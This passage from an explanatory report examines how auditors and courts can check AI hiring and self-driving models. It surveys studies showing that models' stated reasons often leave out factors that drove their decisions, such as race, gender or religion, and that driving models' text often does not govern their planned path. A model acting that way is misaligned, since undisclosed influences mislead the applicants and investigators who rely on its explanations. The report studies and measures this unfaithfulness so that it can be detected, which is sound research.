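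The one-query result may not hold for complicated models either. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews how much computation it takes to find a counterfactual and reports that the amount varies greatly between types of model and is often unknown. Even the company might be unable to find the nearest counterfactual.

### What weights and documents add

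Queries show what a system does with particular cases. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to see inside the system and read the records of how the developer built it.

An auditor with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can inspect its internal calculations. For example, she could train a small program to predict an applicant's age from those calculations. If the program does no better than chance, the hiring model probably isn't using age, and this is stronger evidence than finding no effect of age in a limited set of test applications. If the program can predict age, the calculations contain information about it, but the model may not be using that information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a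 large model thoroughly.

Internal access can also reveal unfair treatment that does not show up in pass rates. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, so an auditor who saw only the decisions would find nothing wrong, but the model penalises one applicant more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income.

Training data, code and documents help an auditor trace a fault to its source, as Uber's account of its design did after the Tempe crash. If the people who rated the training examples were unrepresentative, the model may have learned their biases. Internal test results can show whether the developer knew about a problem and how it responded. With the code and data, an auditor could also retrain the model several times to see whether the reason for a rejection stays the same.

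Companies may object that giving auditors access to their systems would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, under confidentiality agreements. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site.

Queries still matter when an auditor has all of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them the minimum for an informative audit because they show how the system actually behaves. A design document may state that a tool ignores age, but the developers could have been mistaken.

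### Models simple enough to read

An employer could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. According to Günther and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". For high-stakes decisions, she proposed using models whose own rules serve as the explanation.

Whether simple models are less accurate, as critics usually object, seems to depend on the task, judging by the decision trees that Yadav and colleagues trained. On the census data, a tree with 188 parts (branching points and endpoints) was right 85.1% of the time, and one with 1,158 was right 84.6% of the time. On credit defaults, going from 234 parts to 1,030 raised accuracy only from 81.1% to 81.7%. But on the forest data, going from 119 to 4,196 raised it from 77.9% to 87.4%. These figures compare trees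 only with other trees, and few people would call even the 188-part tree easy to read. Still, they suggest that an employer who claims to need a complicated model should have to show how much accuracy it adds.

This option is much less realistic for the part of a self-driving car that interprets camera images, because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. It is more realistic for the rules that decide how the car responds to the objects it detects.

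Hiring tools can have a similar division. The formula in the worked example is easy to read, but the skill match of 0.9 may come from a language model whose workings nobody can read. If that model was wrong about the candidate's experience, the error would carry through to the formula's result.

A readable model can also use a proxy. Anyone can see that its formula penalises employment gaps, but an investigator would need data about applicants to find out that gaps can be a proxy for disability. Several readable models may be equally accurate, so an employer could still choose one that penalises gaps over one that doesn't. But with a readable model, an applicant's lawyer could see the penalty and ask the employer to justify it.

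## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A lawyer can find a penalty for employment gaps by reading a simple hiring formula. Language models seem even more convenient because they can write explanations of their decisions. A hiring model can write a paragraph about why it turned an applicant down, and a driving model can write that it is slowing for a cyclist. These stated reasons are also called the model's chain of thought.

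A model's stated reasons are another output of the system under investigation, not a witness's account of something she saw or did. The model produces them one word at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process checks them against the calculations behind the decision. They still look like testimony because they are in plain English, date from the moment of the decision and mention details of the case.

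The text can still affect the decision, because a model that writes its reasons first then uses them as input when it decides. But the application is also still part of its input, so information can reach the decision either through the written reasons or directly. A 1995 graduation date could directly hurt an applicant even if the text discusses only her lack of management experience.

The gap can be wider in a vision-language-action model, which takes in images, can write text about the scene, and outputs a path. In some of these models, one component writes the text and another chooses the path. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on driving, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

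### Changing the facts or changing the text

Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant and gives her lack of management experience as the reason. An investigator can change her graduation date to 2010 and run the application again. If the model now accepts her and lists her management experience as a strength, the date affected the decision, though neither explanation mentions it.

The investigator can also leave the application unchanged and edit the model's stated reasoning. She replaces the sentence saying the applicant lacks management experience with one saying the applicant has plenty, then lets the model continue from there. If the model still rejects the applicant, the original sentence probably wasn't the reason.

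A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, the graduation date might have led the model to rate the same management experience lower, and that lower rating might have led to the rejection. Editing the stated reason would then change the decision, so the reason did have an effect, but it would still hide the influence of age. Text can also describe a decision accurately without affecting it, as a sports commentator describes a goal.

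### Factors that hiring models leave out

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the test of changing the facts of a case to see whether the decision changes. Using 1,336 pairs of a résumé and a job description, they had seven language models write their reasons and then decide whether to interview the candidate.

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads those 30 and suggests factors that might affect a decision. It doesn't see what the model under test decided.
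2. For each factor, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it, along with a guide to recognising when a text cites it. The filter for edits that change too much else removed 42% of the factors.
3. The model under test decides on the unaltered applications. If it cites a factor in more than 30% of its reasons, the method drops that factor.
4. The model then decides on pairs of applications that differ in one factor, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number each round. A paired test with McNemar's statistic checks whether the factor shifts decisions. The method also reads the reasons in the pairs where the decision flipped, and drops the factor if they cite it in more than 30% of those pairs.

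Dismissing a fact from the résumé as irrelevant counts as citing it, but only repeating it does not. The factors that remain at the end change decisions and are mostly not cited.

| Factor | Models with an unmentioned effect | Size of effect | Favoured candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Five of seven | 2.8 to 5.1 points | Women |
| Race | Five of seven | 2.7 to 5.1 points | People with Black-associated names or affiliations |
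| Spanish ability | One of seven | 4.0 points | People with better Spanish |

The effect of Spanish on QwQ-32B is the most surprising result, because the job was in software engineering and the description didn't ask for any language. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the ability to speak another language.

A similar experiment on loans shows that a model can give convincing reasons for opposite decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application with identical finances, except that one added a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it. Over 2,500 applications, the model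 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

### Factors that the models did mention

Many of the factors that affected hiring decisions appeared in the stated reasons, including how near the candidate lived and whether they had international experience. The published table of hiring results, which covers 13 factors and seven models, lists 23 combinations of factor and model in which the factor had an effect but wasn't mentioned, and another 23 in which it had a significant effect and was mentioned. These counts are rough because several factors are different ways of testing gender or race, and the method drops some frequently cited factors before measuring their effect, but they still show that stated reasons can be informative.

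One race-related factor appeared unusually often in the reasons Grok 4.1 Fast gave. It was in 67.5% of them for unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a reason can mention a factor without acknowledging that it influenced the decision. In the loan experiment, Grok would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant to the finances. The method counts such a dismissal as a mention, so if a model called race irrelevant and then acted on it, the method would not list race as an unmentioned factor. An investigator should worry more about such a model than about one that left race out of its reasons.

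Because of the 30% threshold, "unmentioned" also describes a pattern across decisions, not any single decision. If a factor flipped 100 decisions, the model could cite it in 30 of them and still be counted as leaving it out. And with an effect of 4 points, the factor makes no difference to most applicants, so most of the omissions are correct. An investigator has to re-run an applicant's file to find out whether the omission matters for that applicant.

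Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated in its reasons. The program that judges whether a text cites a factor is less reliable, agreeing with human readers on 84% of 100 samples. It tended to report citations where people found none, so the method probably misses some factors that the model left out of its reasons. The method also can't find a factor that no person or model has suggested.

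All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may leave out different things. Extra training in reasoning doesn't seem to have helped much, though. On the loan applications, the researchers found the same number of unmentioned biases in QwQ-32B, which had such training, as in a related model without it.

The résumés came from an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), who chose the factors to test by hand. They found that realistic hiring prompts brought out biases by race and gender that the models' reasoning didn't mention. These biases were larger than those Arcuschin and colleagues found, at 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to models showing less bias when they write out their reasoning, as earlier work had found. Asking for reasons may therefore make decisions fairer even when the reasons are incomplete.

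### Rewriting a driving model's reasons

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, had four vision-language-action models write their reasons, edited the text, and had each model produce a path from the edited version. For three of the models, the edits included changes to the facts stated in the text. The researchers kept the images and the car's recent movements the same.

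They edited the text in five ways:

- deleting it
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- substituting the decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge right" might become "nudge left"
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that a text about stopping for a pedestrian now says the road is clear

Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. They measured how far each edit moved the path on average and subtracted the movement caused by the paraphrase. If a rewritten decision moved the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect of the new meaning would be 0.5 metres. For comparison, they also blanked the model's cameras. The table gives the average movement in metres.

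| Model (dataset) | Deleted | Filler | Another scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
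| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's and ORION's paths depended mostly on whether there was normal text at all. Replacing the text with filler shifted the paths more than any change to the written decision did. When the researchers rewrote ORION's decision, its path shifted no more than when they paraphrased the text.

Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, was the only one that responded clearly to all three changes of decision, but the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its text made almost no difference, which suggests that it could plan much the same path from the images and the car's recent movements. Its stated reasons therefore seem to have had little influence on the path unless someone replaced them with wrong ones.

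Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so a fifth of its effect could still be important. The distances are easier to judge. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres on average. After six seconds, a car that continues at 5 metres per second would be more than 20 metres ahead of one that brakes gently to a stop from the same speed. Not every edit turned "go" into "stop", but an average of 2 metres suggests the model often didn't follow the new text.

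### Text that matches the path

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described the path correctly. For scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on.

| Model (dataset) | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 59 of 121 | 49% |
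| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 71 of 155 | 46% |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but rewriting the text barely changed the path. The text and the path may both come from the same internal calculations or driving instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's text influenced its path more, but it predicted which side the path took no better than chance.

This measure may overcount the Alpamayo models' contradictions. If the road bends right, a car that nudges left around a parked truck can still end up to the right of where it started. The result is weak evidence that the models contradicted themselves 84 and 62 times, but better evidence that an investigator can't tell from the word "left" where one of these cars was going.

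In the other experiment, the researchers removed an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. They tested three of the four models this way, with 104 to 164 objects per model. The new text never referred to the removed object as if it were still there, so the models' stated reasons depended on what the cameras showed. But the new path didn't always match what the text described. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers judged these cases by eye and don't report how often they occurred.

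### Answering questions about causes

A model might drive well and also correctly identify the causes of a car's behaviour, even if its text doesn't control its path. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with one of these abilities also have the other, using 7,285 questions about real scenes from Boston and Singapore. Suppose the car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a parked car on the right. The light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car has no influence. A model has to tell these apart and say what would happen if one of them changed.

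The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would have scored 45.8%. It was a general-purpose model, Cosmos-Reason-2. Alpamayo-1.5 is built on the same underlying language model but scored only 36.9%, which suggests that training it to drive made it worse at answering such questions. (Answers the software couldn't read counted as wrong, so some models may have scored below chance because of their formatting.)

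Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with average error in predicting the car's real path. UniDrive-VLA predicted paths best but came seventh on the questions. A good answer about causes is therefore no sign that a model plans well. But comparing models can't show whether the text any one of them produces affects the path it predicts.

Chembu and colleagues tested that directly on a single scene by replacing each model's reasons with texts that called for incompatible behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same every time, and so did the path of another model, OpenREAD, whenever it could use the images. The researchers call this an existence proof, which shows that the text can be irrelevant but not how often it is. The KAIST results cover hundreds of scenes and show a small average effect for Alpamayo-1.5, which is compatible with no effect in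 some scenes.

### Looking inside the model

An investigator with access to a model's internal calculations can study them instead of relying on the text it writes. Each layer of a language model or driving model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to read a fact from these numbers. An auditor could use one to look for an applicant's age.

A model may not use everything a probe can read, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the decision changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that many concepts correspond to a direction in the activations, so researchers can shift the activations along a concept's direction or remove that direction.

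Suppose a hiring model represents a résumé with two activations, 2 and 1, and a probe finds the applicant's sex along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The résumé's position along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction from the activations gives 0.8 and −0.6. The position is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the probe can no longer detect the applicant's sex.

The effect on the decision depends on what the model does next:

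| How the model calculates its score | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| First activation + second activation | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 × first activation − 0.6 × second activation | 1 | 1 |

The probe works equally well on both models, but only the model in the top row used the applicant's sex. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and an edit can disturb other information that shares the same direction. In this example, the top model's score might have fallen because the edit also removed information about the applicant's skills.

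Karvonen and Marks used this kind of edit to reduce bias in hiring models by changing how the models represented race and gender internally. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the work as confirmation that those representations cause such biases. This evidence is useful when a model's stated reasons don't mention race or gender, because it connects those traits to the decision without relying on anything the model wrote.

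### A hazard the model represented but didn't avoid

The same distinction matters for a car that fails to brake. Its software may never have registered the obstacle, may have been unable to plan a stop, or may have registered the obstacle but given it too little weight in the plan. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities in Alpamayo-1.5.

The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Given the model's activations for one scene of each kind, a probe could pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most of the plans had the car brake nearly to a stop, but too late.

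The failure persisted when the model could keep revising its plan. In one simulation, a car ahead stopped in the lane, and in 24 scenes the model had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run in which the other car drove on, and it hit the stopped car in 13 of those 24 scenes.

The researchers changed one input at a time to find out what was controlling the plan. Removing the record of the car's recent movements changed the planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the stated reasons with those from another scene had the smallest effect. The model was largely keeping the car at its existing speed. This makes the KAIST comparison look worse for the stated reasons, at least for braking, because the cameras had so little influence on speed.

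In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the text. Still, an investigator who read only the text would have expected a very different plan.

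The researchers then checked whether the model could plan a stop. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by refining a rough version in small steps. At each step, they nudged the path away from the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied, without changing the model's weights. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining failures were in scenes where the obstacle was only 8 metres away. In the simulation with the stopped car, collisions fell from 13 to none. So the model could produce a safe plan, and information about the obstacle was available inside it, but that information had too little effect on the path it planned.

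Cercola and colleagues found something similar in Senna, a model that gives its driving decisions in words. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was a hazard, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

All of the hazards were synthetic, so the 58.1% isn't an estimate of how often such a car would crash. The researchers had to create them because human drivers usually avoid approaching a stationary obstacle at speed, so real recordings rarely show it. A developer who tests only on recorded drives could therefore miss the problem.

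### What internal evidence would require

For an end-to-end model, a probe could partly replace the list of detected objects that investigators had in Tempe. It might show whether the model's activations distinguished a woman with a bicycle from an empty road, and when they began to. But investigators would need the model's weights, the exact software version and the raw sensor data, much as they would for re-simulation. The KAIST researchers were able to run their four models because the developers had released the weights.

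She would also need many labelled examples resembling the crash to train the probe. When Cercola and colleagues took a probe trained on scenes from one simulator and applied it unchanged to another, it could no longer distinguish hazards from harmless scenes. Retraining it on the new scenes helped, but it still had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a moving one. In an investigation, a badly trained probe could wrongly suggest that the car had never registered the victim.

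Some newer methods have one language model describe another's activations in words. These descriptions are easier to read than a probe's output, but they give the investigator more model-written text to check for accuracy.

These methods are still far from ready for ordinary investigations. Huang and colleagues found that most existing tools for exploring a model's internals are for expert auditors, and they describe auditing a hiring model as a speculative application. The studies of hiring and driving models discussed here are laboratory experiments that use invented résumé edits and artificial hazards. For now, a hiring investigator would get an answer sooner by changing the graduation date and running the application again. Internal evidence becomes more useful when she can't think of the right change to make, or when an edit to the résumé would also change something else.

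### Training that ties reasons to actions

Developers could respond by training models so that their reasons and actions have the same source. Most driving models learn to give reasons from text that people or other models wrote after the fact. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead took the reasons from planners that follow written rules. Such a planner might generate several paths, discard the unsafe ones and score the rest. They recorded these steps, turned them into text, and trained a vision-language-action model to write the text and then produce the planner's path.

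In simulation with three cameras, the model's average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without the reasons to 0.26 with them. The share of badly wrong paths fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. A shorter text that gave the planner's choices but not how it reached them cut the error to 0.28 metres, so most of the reduction in error didn't require a detailed explanation.

These results show that learning to write the reasons made the model better at imitating the planner, but not that the reasons it writes are faithful. The text it learned from truthfully describes how the rule-based planner chose its path, because that text comes from the planner's calculations. The trained model is a different system that has learned to reproduce both the text and the path, and it could produce the path without using the text. It also inherits the planner's mistakes. The researchers tested it only in simulation,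 on paths it predicted rather than drove.

Another approach rewards a model for being consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check a driving model's output for five kinds of consistency: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They then trained a driving model by rewarding it for passing these checks and for predicting paths accurately.

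| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Rewarded for accurate paths only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Rewarded by Pinocchio and for accurate paths | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

These figures come from about 20,000 driving scenarios in Germany. The checks made the reasons more consistent and slightly reduced accuracy, but nearly two in five outputs still failed at least one check.

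The researchers also tested their model on rare hazards, using Google's Gemini to add fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. Their model produced an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five successes against three, which could easily be due to chance.

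Gemini also supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and graded the final results. In a separate check, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, so its judgements weren't arbitrary. But a model that learned to match quirks in Gemini's judgements would score well on this test whether or not people found it more consistent.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. AutoVLA's path, for example, usually matched its text, even though rewriting the text had little effect on the path. Training for consistency could also remove a useful warning. If a car writes that it is yielding and then speeds up, an investigator knows not to trust the text. If training makes the text and the path agree, she would have to rewrite the text, as the KAIST researchers did, to find out whether it affected the path.

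## Whether explanations help people spot a bad decision

Even if an explanation gives the real reasons for a model's decision, a recruiter, investigator or juror who reads it may not judge the decision any better. Researchers test whether explanations help by asking people to check an AI's decisions with and without them, and counting how many decisions they judge correctly.

An explanation can change how much people trust a system without making them more accurate. Suppose a hiring tool judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly, so a recruiter who accepts every result is right 80 times. If an explanation makes her suspicious and she overrides 20 results at random, she will correct about 4 mistakes but reverse about 16 correct ones, and be right about 68 times. A more reassuring explanation would bring her back to 80, but she still wouldn't know which results were wrong. To improve her judgement,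 an explanation has to help her override the wrong results rather than the right ones.

### Same recommendations, different highlighted words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 600 members of the public online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It was right about eight people and wrong about six. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, with three women who were professors labelled as teachers and three men who were teachers labelled as professors.

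A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the rest saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns. The researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and chosen biographies on which both gave the same answer. They used simple models so that the highlighting would accurately show which words influenced the recommendations.

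Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations based on job-related words, and 58.0% with explanations based on gendered words. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time.

The highlighting did affect which recommendations people rejected. In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related ones. They also rated the AI less fair, 2.5 out of 5 compared with 3.5. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. But the suspicious participants were no better at picking out the AI's mistakes.

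Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men. Explanations based on gendered words halved that gap, partly because participants misjudged more men. Explanations based on job-related words widened it, because participants became more willing to accept recommendations that matched gender stereotypes.

Whether the gendered highlighting was useful therefore depends on what the reviewer needed to know. It correctly showed that the model relied on gender, which could matter a great deal in a discrimination case, but not whether a particular woman was a professor. The job-related highlighting was also faithful to the model, but it made people less likely to correct the model's mistakes about men.

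### When the explanation shows only a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an explanation shows a proxy for gender instead of gendered words, which at least look suspicious. Their 350 online participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

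Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. In both versions, some people also got a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

When the chart showed gender, people were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. Yet they predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people without the chart did. When the chart showed the applicant's college, people again predicted on-time repayment for fewer women, but they didn't notice the unfairness. One participant explained a decision by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

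After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some people in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the results for the college version.

| What the researchers added | Did more people notice the unfairness? | Gap between women and men |
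|---|---|---|
| Bar chart alone | No | Wider |
| Both disclosures, without the chart | Yes | No clear change |
| Both disclosures, for people who already had the chart | Yes | Narrower |
| Chart and both disclosures, compared with neither | Yes | No clear change |

The last row suggests that the disclosures mostly undid harm the chart had caused, so the third row may not justify giving reviewers a chart and telling them which facts are proxies. The before-and-after comparison also can't show how much people's decisions would have changed with practice alone, because everyone received some disclosure. The disclosure also told participants that decision makers should follow the four-fifths rule, and the researchers then measured fairness with the same ratio, so some participants may have favoured more women simply to comply.

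Some participants deferred to the model even after learning about its bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to notice the proxy bias. Still, participants' decisions were consistently fairer than the model's.

The bar chart also raised accuracy, but a participant could score as more accurate by copying the model's bias. The researchers had added invented genders to real loan records so that women were more often late, and they estimated the correct answers partly from that pattern. An employer that measures recruiters against past performance reviews could have the same problem if those reviews were biased.

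### Warning people that the system may be biased

A newer experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), seems more encouraging. In it, 48 members of the public decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates, sometimes alone, sometimes with an AI's recommendation, and sometimes with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers, so the charts didn't describe a real model.

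Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates was 27 percentage points for people working alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. The researchers concluded that the charts made people fairer.

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce large gaps in accuracy between groups by chance. Someone deciding eight cases sees only four candidates from each group, so one extra mistake changes that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. If every participant were unbiased and right 60% of the time, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Those are close to the reported gaps, so the charts may have had little or no effect. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant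 effect from the unequal numbers, but this calculation is a good reason to repeat the experiment with equal numbers.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it explained them but were no more accurate. Some of the additional recommendations they accepted must have been wrong, yet a vendor could present the result as evidence that explanations build trust.

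### Whether a human reviewer corrects a biased hiring tool

Employers can argue that a biased tool did no harm because a person made the final decision, much as Workday argues that its customers decide. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a paper Wilson, Sim and colleagues presented in October 2025, cites a survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. The researchers tested whether such reviewers would correct a biased AI.

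Researchers asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants first chose without an AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés.

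In the study described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants who received no AI recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI favoured either group, participants favoured it too. When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its recommendations about 90% of the time.

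Similar reviewers chose evenly without a biased tool and unevenly with one, so their involvement did not stop the tool from affecting the outcome. This seriously weakens the defence that a human made the final decision. A recruiter's approval shows that she could have overruled the recommendation, but not that she would have made the same choice without it.

The candidates were equally qualified, though, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment can't show that they would have rejected a clearly stronger applicant on its advice. It is most relevant to jobs with several good candidates, where a recommendation can settle a near-tie. A single choice between equals doesn't look like a mistake, so a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time may never notice that the tool keeps settling ties the same way.

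An employer that wants to rely on its recruiters to judge independently of the tool could test whether they do by hiding the tool's recommendation for a random tenth of applications. If recruiters choose similar shares of each group with and without the recommendation, the tool probably isn't shifting their choices between groups. Counting how often they agree with the tool would be less informative, because a careful recruiter will often agree with a good recommendation.

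Wilson and colleagues tested recommendations rather than explanations. Adding explanations might not solve the problem. In a 2024 study by Cecil and colleagues, cited by Fabeyo, people still relied too heavily on AI recommendations that came with explanations. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the Washington researchers call for regulation that covers unintentional harms as well as intentional ones, which would be important here because a recruiter can pass on a tool's bias without intending to discriminate.

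### Passengers, jurors and blame

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis, concentrates on passengers, who usually want to know whether the car is behaving sensibly, rather than investigators, who want to know why it failed. One study in the thesis asked 101 people what they needed from explanations in various driving situations. It included a quiz as well as questions about trust, which is sensible because someone who understands a car better may rightly trust it less.

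In a second study, 39 people rode in a physical driving simulator. Omeiza varied the accuracy of the car's perception system and how specific its explanations were, then measured how safe passengers felt. Varying the accuracy matters because passengers might feel just as safe in a worse car if its explanations were vague enough to hide its perception errors.

Omeiza chose fairly general explanations because they were for passengers. He argues that incident investigators would need comprehensive ones that are guaranteed to be correct and faithful.

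It is harder to test whether explanations improve how people assign blame, because there is often no agreed right answer. After the Tempe crash, for example, one juror could hear that the software kept predicting the woman would stay where she was, and another that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. Both statements are true, but the first might direct blame towards a technical limitation and the second towards a choice the company made. If the jurors then blamed different parties, this would show that the explanations had influenced them, but not which juror had judged better.

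Researchers could at least test whether jurors understand the facts by asking them whether the car would have braked earlier without the delay, then comparing their answers with a re-run of the software. In the professor-and-teacher experiment, changing the highlighted words changed people's opinion of an AI even though its recommendations stayed the same, which is a reason to run such tests before relying on an explanation in court.

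### Which kinds of help worked

Specific help was the most promising in these experiments. Goyal and colleagues' participants treated women more equally when they learned that certain colleges were associated with women and could also see how the model used the college. One participant who had heard only a general warning about proxies thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to identify a biased prediction from the chart. Similarly, in the planted-cue test on dog photographs, only people who had both a warning and a way to test a named cue rejected the bad model.

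A hiring tool could show recruiters how many points it deducted for an employment gap, with a note that such a gap can be a proxy for disability. It could also show the score without that deduction, so recruiters could see directly whether the gap changed the result. The experiments described here didn't test that last feature.

Wilson and colleagues found that preparing reviewers could also help. Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high or low status. This raised their chance of selecting candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%. Employers could also ask recruiters to record their own choice before they see the tool's, since participants chose evenly without a recommendation.

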